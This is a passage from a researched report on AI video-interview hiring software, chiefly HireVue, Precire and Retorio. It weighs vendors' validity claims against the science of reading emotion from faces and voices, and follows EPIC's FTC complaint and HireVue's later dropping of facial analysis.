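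Faster hiring benefits applicants as well as Hilton, but all three of Hilton's results are compatible with a score that has no criterion validity. If Hilton had picked applicants at random, it would also have filled its vacancies within days and saved nearly all the interviewing hours. It would have increased diversity hires too, if the applicants were more varied than the people its managers used to choose.

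A few of the published results bore on criterion validity because they covered turnover or promotion, which reflect how hires turn out. In its release for the 2014 fiscal year, HireVue reported lower staff turnover among customers than before they adopted its platform, and a 24 percent cut in recruiting costs. A vendor list, *Hirevue B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, credits the Boston Red Sox with a 30 percent "promotion lift" in a sales academy. However, these figures concern whole recruitment programmes, and a stronger economy or better training could have produced the same change. They cannot separate the effect of the automated score from that of the video interview, or isolate the contribution of facial analysis.

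Re:work, a small Chicago nonprofit that trains unemployed people for careers in technology, used to admit almost anyone to its eight-week programme, and many burned out early. It then began putting every applicant through HireVue's assessment first, hoping to identify those with the most motivation, curiosity and grit. It could have tested the assessment properly and cheaply by scoring one more intake and admitting people as before. Within eight weeks, it would have known whether those with high scores were more likely to finish.

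### Other vendors and other countries

Human, a London start-up launched in October 2017 (Weekes, *Emotional AI*, 2017), made the boldest claims. In a press release that Onrec carried, it promised to reveal during a live interview whether people were lying, curious, judgmental, passionate or nervous. In DataIQ's *If you're happy and you know it*, its founder, Yi Xu, described a recorded version in which candidates filmed their answers to between five and ten questions and software turned their "micro-expressions" (very brief facial movements) into emotion and personality scores. Checking the claim about lying would require recorded interviews in which the false answers were known, and employers rarely have that information.

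Knockri, a Toronto company, analysed facial expressions and eye movements to rate qualities such as confidence and collaboration. Knockri had signed up IBM by the time Pettit described it in 2018. VCV, which the Post called a competitor of HireVue, analysed candidates' voices and answers in telephone interviews.

Precire, a German company based in Aachen, also worked by telephone. Applicants to the insurer Talanx spent fifteen minutes describing their idea of a perfect day to an automated phone line, according to Human Resources Manager's *Passend gestimmt* (2019). The software inferred their personality from features such as how often they used particular words and how they built their sentences, with little regard for what they said. In CGTN's *German firm employs AI for recruitment*, Torsten Leue, a Talanx director, says the assessment cost about 1,000 euros per executive candidate and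 took about half an hour, replacing an assessment centre that lasted several days. Another firm, Talentcube, applied Precire's analysis to recorded video applications. In its *Introduction to communication style analysis with PRECIRE*, Talentcube promised employers a "scientifically sound evaluation" of how supportive, authoritarian or motivating an applicant was.

People disagreed about whether Precire analysed the voice. *Communication* (Tangens, 2019), a speech presenting the company with a satirical award for privacy offenders, lists pitch, volume and rhythm among the things measured. But Thomas Belker, who had left Talanx's board to become Precire's chief executive in May 2019, said in AlgorithmWatch's *Defective computing* that the psychological profile used only language, such as word choice and sentence structure, and not pitch or similar features. Employers that thought they were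 buying voice analysis may therefore have been buying analysis of a transcript.

Precire advertised half a million characteristics, the same number as HireVue's data points. Uwe Kanning, a professor of business psychology, suspected that the company had reached that number by combining a much smaller set of variables. He also pointed out that none of the studies in a book on Precire's scientific basis was independent of the vendor. According to Tangens, Precire compared a speaker with people in its database who had taken psychological tests, and gave the speaker the results of those who spoke similarly. For executives, it used speeches on YouTube by board members of 30 large German companies. Prepared speeches are an odd standard for judging casual talk about a weekend. They also show how people in senior posts talk, which may have little to do with how well they manage.

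The recruitment agency Randstad was a Precire customer. Andreas Bolder, who was responsible for internal human resources there, found the analysis a useful way to start a conversation in an interview. But he couldn't say whether the software had selected better candidates or reduced staff turnover, because too many other things affected both.

Retorio, a spin-off from the Technical University of Munich, worked from video. Its *Video recruitment done right* claims that the software reliably detects the five standard personality traits from short recordings. To its credit, the company states plainly that the software measures how people come across, not how they see themselves, which is known as apparent personality. It justifies this choice by arguing that in a workplace, observers' ratings add to the predictive validity of self-ratings. That may well be true of colleagues who have seen someone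 work for a year, but it is much less certain for strangers who have seen a five-minute video. The founders told Munich Startup that the software could assess a candidate without anyone watching the recording.

Retorio's promises about bias are harder to accept. Retorio's *Template interal Employees*, a letter for employers to send to their staff, says the software lets a company see applicants as several thousand recruiters would, and so helps eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism. Averaging the judgments of thousands of recruiters cancels out their individual quirks, but the model will still learn any prejudice that most of them share. Retorio's *Template external applicant* nevertheless assures candidates that their gender, skin colour and dialect have no influence. Journalists at a Bavarian broadcaster later found that putting on glasses could change the result, according to Inverse's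 *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*.

In South Korea the technology spread fastest through inAIR, a product of the software company Midas IT. More than 500 companies were using it by September 2018, including the electronics retailer LG Hiplaza, according to ETRI (2018), a Korean research institute that described the product as a convergence of neuroscience, big data and AI. In a Reuters report republished by the World Economic Forum (2020), a Midas IT manager said that employers could check 37 capabilities through games. Reuters also reviewed an unnamed Korean video system that counted expressions of "fear" and "joy" as candidates introduced themselves. The system then asked what they would do if they saw their boss buying a personal gift with the company credit card.

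Some accounts of the Korean systems went beyond what the equipment could measure. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Have You Adapted to 'AI Myeonjeop'?* that AI interviews evaluate everything from facial expressions and pitch to subtle fluctuations in brainwaves, although candidates use only a microphone and a webcam, which cannot record brainwaves. The newspaper may have misunderstood what a vendor said about neuroscience, but applicants who read the article had no way of knowing that.

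### A survey of the industry's claims

The broadest evidence on how such companies advertised comes from 2021. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, tried to find every hiring service that claimed to infer candidates' emotions or related states. They first searched a business directory for terms such as "emotion recognition", but this missed companies they already knew about, such as Retorio, whose entry had only general labels like "Machine Learning". They then went through the websites of 3,195 human resources software suppliers by hand between May and July 2021 and found 229 that qualified, or about 7 percent.

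Not all of the 229 companies analysed faces. The category included services that analysed text or inferred "soft skills", and HireVue still qualified because of its speech and text analysis after it had given up facial analysis. The researchers relied on what the companies advertised and acknowledged that they might have misclassified some. They also left out websites that weren't in English, and so probably missed much of the German and Korean market.

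They found that most of the advertising offered to solve one of three problems for employers: inaccurate hiring decisions, candidates who didn't fit the organisation, and candidates who misrepresented themselves. ZappyHire promised to improve hiring accuracy by 72 percent. Retorio offered to "reveal hidden soft skills and traits". QPage, which sold automated interviews, argued that choosing the right person was beyond ordinary comprehension and best left to professional software.

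Roemmich and colleagues found that vendors who called their software "objective" generally meant that it applied the same criteria to everyone, not that its inferences about people were correct. By "unbiased", vendors usually meant that a machine had replaced a person, and they described no technical work to remove bias from the machine. HireVue, which did describe testing and retraining, was therefore more forthcoming than most. Roemmich and colleagues also argue that vendors treated AI as all-powerful and all-knowing. That is an interpretation, and they openly oppose the technology, but readers can check the advertisements they quote.

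### The case against human interviewers

The vendors' best argument was that human recruiters judge candidates badly. Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, called recruiters' thinking the "ultimate black box" and said that people are rejected all the time over their looks or their shoes. Mondragon said that humans are inconsistent by nature. Decades of research support these criticisms, and the revised validity estimate for unstructured interviews is only 0.19, so a replacement would not have to predict job performance well to do better.

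Consistency also matters because random disagreement between interviewers weakens the correlation between their ratings and anything else. If half the variance in unstructured interview ratings is noise of this kind, software that made the same judgments without the noise would raise the validity from 0.19 to about 0.27 (0.19 divided by the square root of 0.5), a considerable gain. This requires the software to judge something at least as relevant as what the interviewers were judging. An employer can also get much of the gain from a structured interview with several raters, without analyzing anyone's face.

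Larsen also argued that when 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 will be rejected with or without AI. This is true, but the employer is paying for help choosing the right person to hire.

HireVue's system was also a black box. The Post reported that the company did not always know how the software decided who would be a top performer, and that it did not tell candidates their scores. But people can test software in ways they cannot test a recruiter. They can submit the same recording twice, change only the lighting, or score 10,000 old interviews overnight and compare the results with personnel files. This is a good reason to prefer software to human judgment, provided that outsiders are allowed to test it.

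As of November 2019, HireVue had declined to make its system available for an independent audit. It said that a board of expert advisers regularly reviewed its approach, and Larsen said only that the company was exploring how an audit might work. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed with the Federal Trade Commission that month, alleged that HireVue had not ensured the accuracy, reliability or validity of its assessments. HireVue may have had private validation results for particular customers, but the public could see only the company's assurances, its customers' savings, and a handful of academic studies of models that mostly predicted raters' impressions.

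## The scientific dispute over reading people from faces and voices

HireVue's chief psychologist said that facial movements helped show how excited a candidate was about a task. This relied on the idea that certain emotions produce the same recognisable expressions in nearly everyone, which psychologists had debated for decades. In July 2019, four months before EPIC's complaint, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues concluded in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that the evidence for this idea was too weak to justify how companies were using it.

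### The case for typical expressions

The American psychologist Paul Ekman did more than anyone to popularise the idea. In the best-known work, he read short stories to the Fore, a remote people in Papua New Guinea, and asked each listener to show how his face would look if the story were about him. Barrett and colleagues report that 34 American students then watched videotapes of nine of the Fore and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73 percent of the time for happiness, 68 percent for sadness, 51 percent for anger and 18 percent for fear. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time.

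Ekman and others inferred that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical expression. The one for anger combines lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. This theory, the basic emotion view, allows for exceptions because people hide their feelings or follow local customs about showing them. But it assumes that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) says that the developers of several recognition tools took this link for granted. Microsoft went further in 2018, when its website described eight states, including contempt, as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

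Academic defenders of the theory now argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, and that the expressions vary with culture and situation. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner make this case in a companion article to the review, according to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the journal issue. They expect machine learning to map these patterns eventually. This theory is more plausible than one of six fixed expressions, but it gives less support to software that reads an emotion from the face alone.

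### What the 2019 review found

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, had long criticized the basic emotion view. She wrote the review with the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, the computer scientists Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez, and Seth Pollak, who studies emotion in children. Adolphs and Pollak had themselves published research that assumed emotions have typical expressions, and the review lists some of it as examples of the problem. According to the Waisman Center's *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science, report warns*, the group reviewed more than 1,000 published findings.

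They set four conditions for inferring an emotion from an expression. One is reliability, which here means how often an emotion comes with the expected expression, not how consistent a test score is.

| Condition | Question, using anger | Result for spontaneous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often do angry people scowl? | Weak for the six emotions overall |
| Specificity | How rarely do people scowl when they are not angry? | Mostly unknown, because few studies report it |
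| Generalisability | Does the pattern hold in other studies and populations? | Limited, with no measurements from small, remote societies |
| Validity | Is the person really angry? | Hardly ever tested |

The review counts reliability or specificity of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. The main figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people showed the expected expression in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the averages for particular emotions ranged from 11 to 35 percent. The strength of the expression had a correlation of 0.31 with the measure of emotion.

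Validity is the hardest condition to meet because no instrument detects anger. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity do not show a consistent pattern for each emotion, so researchers mostly compare faces with people's own reports of what they feel. Those reports may also be wrong, so some of the weakness in the results could come from poor measurement of the emotion.

Smiles, which are more common than scowls in job interviews, are also ambiguous. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, although psychologists have often treated it as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way, and all eight in the first did so while interacting with someone.

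An airport study comes closer to the situation of someone judging a candidate. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers asked 110 passengers who had just reported lost luggage how they felt, and asked the counter agents to judge the passengers' feelings. In video excerpts of 40 of these conversations, supposedly genuine smiles were strongly associated with the agents' impression of good humour, but only weakly with what the passengers reported. A model trained on the agents' ratings would have learned to associate these smiles with good humour.

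The older evidence had looked so strong because most of it tested whether people agreed about the meaning of posed photographs. An earlier meta-analysis covered 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants, and 95 percent of the studies used posed expressions. When the person in the photograph came from the viewer's own culture, viewers chose the expected emotion between 72 and 93 percent of the time. In nearly all the experiments they had to choose from a short list, so a viewer who thought a scowling man looked puzzled could not say so if the list offered only six emotions and puzzlement was not one of them.

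Agreement falls when viewers can use their own words, and it falls especially far outside industrial societies. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults in Tanzania and 45 adults in the United States. The Americans gave the expected emotion or a synonym 73 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the Hadza. The Hadza described states of mind in 70 percent of their labels, compared with 97 percent for the Americans. Barrett is also an author of this paper.

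Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They suggest that software might one day classify emotions by combining facial movements with posture, voice, bodily measurements and knowledge of the person and situation. But they object to reading emotions from facial movements alone, which they write is incomplete at best and may have no validity at all, however sophisticated the algorithm.

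### What a scowl is worth as evidence

Barrett told the Waisman Center that people scowl, on average, about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. The chance that a scowling person is angry may be different, because it also depends on how often people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a stomach ache, and on how common anger is.

Suppose that people scowl in 5 percent of their other moments, and that they are angry in 5 percent of all moments. Both of these figures are assumptions. In 10,000 moments, the counts would be:

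| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Not angry | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Of the 600 scowls, 125 come from angry moments, or about 21 percent. In symbols, this is

P(angry | scowl) = (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21.

A scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5 percent to 21. But software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about four times in five, and it would miss three quarters of the moments of anger. The absence of a scowl is almost no evidence against anger, since it lowers the probability only from 5 percent to 4.

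The answer depends heavily on how often people are assumed to scowl when they are not angry. If they scowled in 1 percent of those moments, a scowl would mean anger 57 percent of the time. If they scowled in 10 percent of them, perhaps because they were concentrating on a hard interview question, the figure would be 12 percent. The missing research on specificity matters because a vendor cannot work out how often its software is right from the behaviour of angry people alone.

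### A disagreement about the same numbers

Durán and Fernández-Dols, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, published a fuller version in 2021, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They found that, on average, an emotion occurred with its full expected expression in about one episode in eight (a rate of 0.13). Including partial expressions raised the rate to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected expressions.

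Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It was larger than 76 percent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

Witkower and colleagues are right that a correlation of 0.30 is substantial by the standards of their field, and it would be hard to explain if faces and feelings were unrelated. But as with a hiring test, a correlation of that size is enough to pick the person with the stronger feeling from a pair only about 60 percent of the time. That is useful to a researcher comparing averages across hundreds of people, but much less useful to a recruiter deciding about one candidate.

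The example in the background section generously assumed a correlation of 0.6 between facial movement and emotional state. Using this figure of 0.30 instead reduces the correlation across the whole chain, from face to job performance, from about 0.07 to about 0.03. Enthusiasm may show on the face more clearly than the six emotions in these studies do, but a vendor would have to demonstrate that.

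### Actors, internet videos and cultures

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tried to allow for more varied expressions by using 604 published photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Earlier studies had usually asked untrained people to pose for a one-line prompt such as "You have been insulted".

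A sample of 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the faces. Three trained coders recorded the facial action units in the photographs. The researchers then checked how often the actors had used the expected expression for each emotion. The expressions were at least moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise. The researchers also had a program group the scenarios by their emotional ratings. It produced 80 groups, 34 of which had at least moderately consistent expressions. The expressions in only one of these 34 groups resembled the expected expression for a single emotion, fear, and the resemblance was moderate.

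Still photographs don't show the timing of an expression, and actors may avoid the obvious expression because it looks like bad acting. Some categories also had very few scenarios, with only two for awe. But anger had 128, and the actors did not consistently scowl in those.

Scherer and colleagues got a more positive result when they filmed 20 professional actors in Munich producing short emotional outbursts. They hold a third view, that the face reflects a person's successive judgments about an event, such as whether it is new, pleasant or possible to cope with. The actors used many of the movements this theory predicts, and observers inferred the emotions from similar movements. Under this theory, several emotions can share a movement, so a raised eyebrow might show that something was unexpected without showing whether the person was afraid or pleased. Because the outbursts were acted,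 they are better evidence of how people communicate emotions than of how people look when they feel them.

The largest study in favour of shared expressions, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries instead of relying on actors. It measured how often 16 kinds of expression appeared in settings such as weddings and sporting competitions. The associations between expressions and settings were 70 percent preserved across 12 regions of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are mainly local conventions.

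An essay republished by Pocket as *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* cites a study of more than six million internet videos, apparently this one, as an example of confusing movement with meaning. Human raters supplied the system's training labels, and they could not know what the people in the videos felt. The objection is sound but limited. The study shows that faces people describe in similar terms appear in similar situations. It does not show what the people felt, since guests may smile at a wedding they are not enjoying.

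*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) addresses this gap by linking expressions to emotional experience. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is better evidence for the defenders because it concerns what people felt. It also suggests that combinations of movements carry information that a search for six fixed expressions would miss. However, a pattern that is clear across thousands of videos can still be of little use for judging the person in any one of them.

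Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people produce expressions in largely the same way across cultures, with some differences. Expressions could still be unreliable signs of emotion, because people everywhere could scowl in the same small share of their angry moments. When students watched stressful films with a high-status experimenter in the room, Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles, while American students kept the same expressions as before. This difference matters for job interviews because applicants also perform for someone with power over the outcome.

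### How well software reads the face

Software can misidentify facial movements before anyone interprets them. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert coders on facial action units more than 90 percent of the time under ideal conditions, with a well-lit, unobstructed face seen from the front in a controlled pose. In a 2017 competition using everyday images, accuracy was below 83 percent. The F1 score, which better reflects performance on rare movements, was below 0.65 out of 1. Home webcam recordings probably fall between these two cases.

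Such errors further weaken the inference from a scowl to anger. If 65 percent of the scowls a program detects are real, and a person who isn't scowling is no more likely to be falsely recorded as scowling when angry than when not, then under the earlier assumptions a detected scowl would coincide with anger about 15 percent of the time instead of 21. In 2021 Le Mau and colleagues stopped using automatic coding because their trained coders found that it systematically miscoded certain movements.

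Commercial products usually went on to name an emotion. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight of them on 937 videos showing the six standard emotions, some posed and some spontaneous. The products identified the emotion correctly in 48 to 62 percent of the videos, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. Human observers did better. The best two products came close to them on posed expressions, but all eight did worse on spontaneous ones, which are what an employer would want to read.

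Errors can also fall more heavily on one group. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as the smiles widened. The study did not involve job applicants or hiring software. Still, if a similar bias lowered one group's final scores by just 0.15 standard deviations, and an employer passed the top tenth of the other group, about 7.6 percent of the affected group would pass, a ratio of 0.76 that falls short of the four-fifths rule.

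These results are for products from 2018 to 2020, and current models are probably better at recognising movements and at matching human labels. Better recognition does not remove the other problem, because the 21 percent in the scowl example was already calculated for software that detects every scowl and reports no false ones.

### Emotion and personality in the voice

Research on voices has developed similarly. In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures* (2001), Scherer, Banse and Wallbott had German actors speak meaningless sentences in angry, sad, fearful, joyful and neutral voices. Listeners in nine countries identified the intended emotion 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 74 percent in Germany to 52 percent in Indonesia. Tone of voice communicates emotion across languages, although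 listeners do better with speakers from their own country.

But the actors were trying to communicate, and the listeners chose from a short list of answers. Candidates usually try to hide their nerves, and the vocal features that software measures have many causes. A candidate may pause because of anxiety, careful thought, a second language or a slow internet connection. The essay on Pocket argues that emotion's link to the voice varies as much as its link to the face.

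Inferring personality from a voice is a separate matter, and there is some evidence for it. Stern, Schild and colleagues (2021), in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?*, combined 11 datasets covering 2,217 people. Among both men and women, those with lower voices described themselves as more dominant and more extraverted. A recording may therefore carry some information about how speakers see themselves, as well as how they come across to listeners.

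This finding is of little use to an employer. Conscientiousness, the trait with the best record of predicting job performance, was not among the traits the researchers linked to pitch. Pitch also differs greatly between men and women, so a model that rewarded a low voice without adjusting for sex would mostly reward men. A model that did adjust for sex could use only the smaller differences within each sex.

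### Predicting performance without a theory of emotion

A vendor that claims only to predict job performance can reply that this dispute is irrelevant, since an insurer can charge more for red cars without knowing why their drivers crash. HireVue came close to this approach with its custom assessments, which it trained on employees' work records.

The reply avoids much of the criticism. The vendor no longer has to show that a smile means happiness, and the scowl calculation no longer applies because the software isn't meant to detect anger. A movement could mean different things in different people and still predict performance on average. Recorded interviews also hold part of the situation constant, since every candidate answers the same questions alone in front of a camera. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on emotions, not on job performance, and wrote that predicting people's actions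 from their faces would have to wait for future research. Their review therefore does not refute a purely predictive claim.

It does give reasons to expect such predictions to be less accurate in a different situation. If the meaning of a movement depends on the situation, its correlation with performance may too. HireVue's employers recorded current employees and then scored applicants. An employee who smiles during the recording may like working there, while an applicant who smiles may be following advice from a website. Once applicants learn that smiling raises the score, smiling will distinguish between them less well. Testing the model on other employees from the same group guards against chance patterns but not against this problem. The vendor therefore needs to test it on applicants and compare their scores with their later performance in the job.

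The same applies to a new job. Smiling might go with high sales in a phone shop because customers respond to it, but have no connection with performance in a warehouse. Without a theory, the vendor needs new evidence for each kind of work, or data from enough different jobs to show that the pattern is general.

A good overall correlation can hide the fact that a score is useless for one group. Suppose that smiling correlates 0.25 with performance among the 80 percent of employees who belong to one cultural group, and not at all among the other 20 percent. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation for all employees is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20, even though the smile score does not predict performance in the smaller group. An audit of selection rates would not reveal this, since both groups smile equally often and pass at the same rate. The vendor has to measure the correlation separately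 in each group, which requires a large sample.

The predictive defence also does not apply to HireVue's standard assessments, which were trained on evaluators' ratings, or to the company's statements about excitement and "personal stability".

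## The complaint, HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis and its two audits, 2019 to 2021

By early November 2019, HireVue's best remaining defence of facial analysis was that it improved predictions of job performance, regardless of what faces revealed about emotion. The company had published no figures that would let outsiders check this. Over the next fourteen months, it faced a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, stopped building facial analysis into new assessments, and hired two outside auditors. Its executives also began to say that facial data had added very little to the predictions.

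### EPIC's complaint

On 6 November 2019 the campaign group EPIC filed a complaint with the FTC accusing HireVue of deceptive and unfair business practices, both of which the FTC can act against. A claim to consumers is deceptive if the company has no reasonable basis for it. EPIC applied this test to one claim, HireVue's assurance to candidates that it did not use facial recognition technology. HireVue meant that its software did not try to identify anyone, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). EPIC replied that the FTC's definition of facial recognition covers software that analyses the geometry of a face to predict expression or emotion.

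HireVue was using the term in its usual sense, but a candidate who read the assurance could easily have concluded that the software ignored faces, so EPIC had a point. The charge left out a more important claim, that HireVue's approach predicted performance more accurately than human evaluators did. If EPIC had called that claim deceptive, the case would have depended on whether HireVue's validation studies gave the claim a reasonable basis.

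EPIC's broader charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. EPIC argued that candidates lost privacy because they could not know how secret algorithms used their data, and lost money when a score kept them from getting a job. It said candidates could not avoid these harms because 700 companies used HireVue's assessments and candidates could not opt out. It also argued that no benefit outweighed the harm, since HireVue had not shown that its algorithms worked and employers had other ways to assess people.

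The figure of 700 was probably too high, because it matches HireVue's total number of customers. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Kevin Parker, the chief executive, later said only about 20 percent of customers used the automated scoring, which would be about 140 companies. Parker also said that some of these companies let candidates opt out, but people who wanted a job at one of the others still had no real choice.

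EPIC's argument about lost money depends on whether HireVue's scores were valid. Every selection method turns most applicants away, and it is hard to call a rejection unfair if the score accurately predicted how well the person would have done the job. EPIC had no evidence that the scores were inaccurate, and could hardly have got any without the company's data. It argued instead that HireVue had not ensured their accuracy, reliability or validity, which the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence require. These guidelines are not law, though more than 250 experts had endorsed them. EPIC also cited AI principles that the United States had endorsed, issued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The FTC may consider established public policies when it decides whether a practice is unfair, but it may not make them the main ground for its decision.

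EPIC asked the FTC to halt the automatic scoring and make HireVue's algorithms and criteria public. Publishing them would have told candidates what counted towards their scores, but not whether the scores predicted anything. Parker later told SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, that HireVue could publish its algorithms but that this would not help, because it had thousands of customised models. He was probably right about that. A list of how well each kind of assessment had predicted later performance would have been more useful and would not have exposed trade secrets.

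### No public action by the FTC

The FTC declined to comment when EPIC filed the complaint. EPIC's page on the case lists no response from the agency, and no public action against HireVue is known. The FTC does not normally announce its investigations, so it may have investigated and dropped the matter. EPIC had some reason to hope for action, because one of its earlier complaints, about Facebook's use of facial recognition, had contributed to a 2019 settlement between the FTC and Facebook, according to EPIC's notice of the filing (EPIC, 2019).

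In February 2020, EPIC petitioned the FTC to write general rules for commercial AI and gave HireVue as one example. It cited survey results in which 67 percent of people found automated decisions in job interviews unacceptable. Nearly six years later, Chris Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

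### The withdrawal

HireVue dropped facial analysis about ten months before it announced the change.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | HireVue sets up an expert advisory board, and its AI fairness expert resigns |
| 6 November 2019 | EPIC files its complaint |
| March 2020 | HireVue stops building facial analysis into new assessments |
| April and May 2020 | ORCAA carries out its audit |
| October 2020 | Landers completes the summary of his audit |
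| 15 December 2020 | ORCAA dates its report |
| 12 January 2021 | HireVue announces the removal and releases ORCAA's report |

The March date comes from SHRM. In its press release, HireVue (2021) wrote only that it had removed the component "early in 2020". The removal applied to new assessments. ORCAA reported that HireVue was removing facial features from existing models as each came up for annual review, and was still doing so in December 2020. If every review happened on time, HireVue would have removed the last of these features by about March 2021.

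Some candidates therefore still had their facial movements scored after the company had decided this added almost nothing. HireVue has not said how many. Parker said the company helped screen more than six million videos in 2020, but for some of these it only transcribed the answers. HireVue could have told the affected candidates and employers in March, even though there was a practical reason to delay the change itself, since a model without its facial features has to be retrained and checked again for adverse impact.

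### The reasons HireVue gave

In its official explanation, HireVue wrote that language software had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value to assessments". Parker said in interviews that public concern had also played a part. In Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), he said facial analysis had been "adding some value for customers", but not enough to justify the concern it caused.

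These reasons are compatible, because a company can easily give up a small benefit once it becomes embarrassing. By March 2020 EPIC's complaint had been with the FTC for four months, and an Illinois law requiring candidates' consent had been in force since January. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Engler, 2021) reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, had already resigned over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. HireVue's press release called the removal proactive and mentioned the board, but did not mention the complaint or the resignation.

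ORCAA also recorded worries that facial analysis might make candidates uncomfortable, and that the software might send people with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often than others, with unclear effects on their chances.

HireVue did not concede that the scientists were right. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told SHRM that facial movements had correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Wired he was surprised that HireVue had dropped what he called a keystone feature of the product.

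In *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) explained the decision to drop facial analysis by saying that adding "non-verbal data" to language data brought no significant gain in prediction. Non-verbal data would normally include the voice, but HireVue at first removed only visual analysis and dropped vocal features later. EPIC (2021) objected that analysing intonation posed privacy and discrimination risks similar to those of facial analysis. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors and that HireVue was reviewing them for bias.

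Both announcements refer to published research behind the decision, and Zuloaga linked to it. Neither announcement gives the number of candidates, the jobs studied or the measure of performance, and the study is now hard to find. A white paper that Zuloaga and three colleagues published later in 2021 describes how HireVue scored the words in an interview but does not compare models with and without facial data.

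### 29 percent of a score and 0.25 percent of predictive power

In October 2019 Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief psychologist, said that facial action units could make up 29 percent of a person's score. In January 2021 Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent in jobs with a lot of customer contact. The 2019 figure is more than 100 times the usual 2021 figure, but both could be true even of the same model, because a model can give the face a large weight without gaining much accuracy from it.

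HireVue did not publicly define either figure, so the following example only illustrates how this could work. Suppose a model boils each interview down to a words score and a face score. The words score correlates 0.40 with job performance, the face score correlates 0.38 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.90 with each other. All three numbers are invented. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary regression gives them these weights:

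words: (0.40 − 0.90 × 0.38) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.305

face: (0.38 − 0.90 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.105

The face gets 0.105 out of a total of 0.410, or about 26 percent of the weight. To find the share of variance in performance that the model explains, one multiplies each weight by that score's correlation with performance and adds the results:

0.305 × 0.40 + 0.105 × 0.38 ≈ 0.162

The words score alone would explain 16.0 percent of the variance in performance (0.40²). Adding the face score, which takes 26 percent of the weight, would increase that by only 0.2 percentage points and raise the correlation with performance from 0.400 to 0.403.

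In this example, the face score is nearly a copy of the words score. The regression still gives it some weight because averaging two imperfect measures of the same thing removes a little of the error. The example fits Zuloaga's explanation to SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely.

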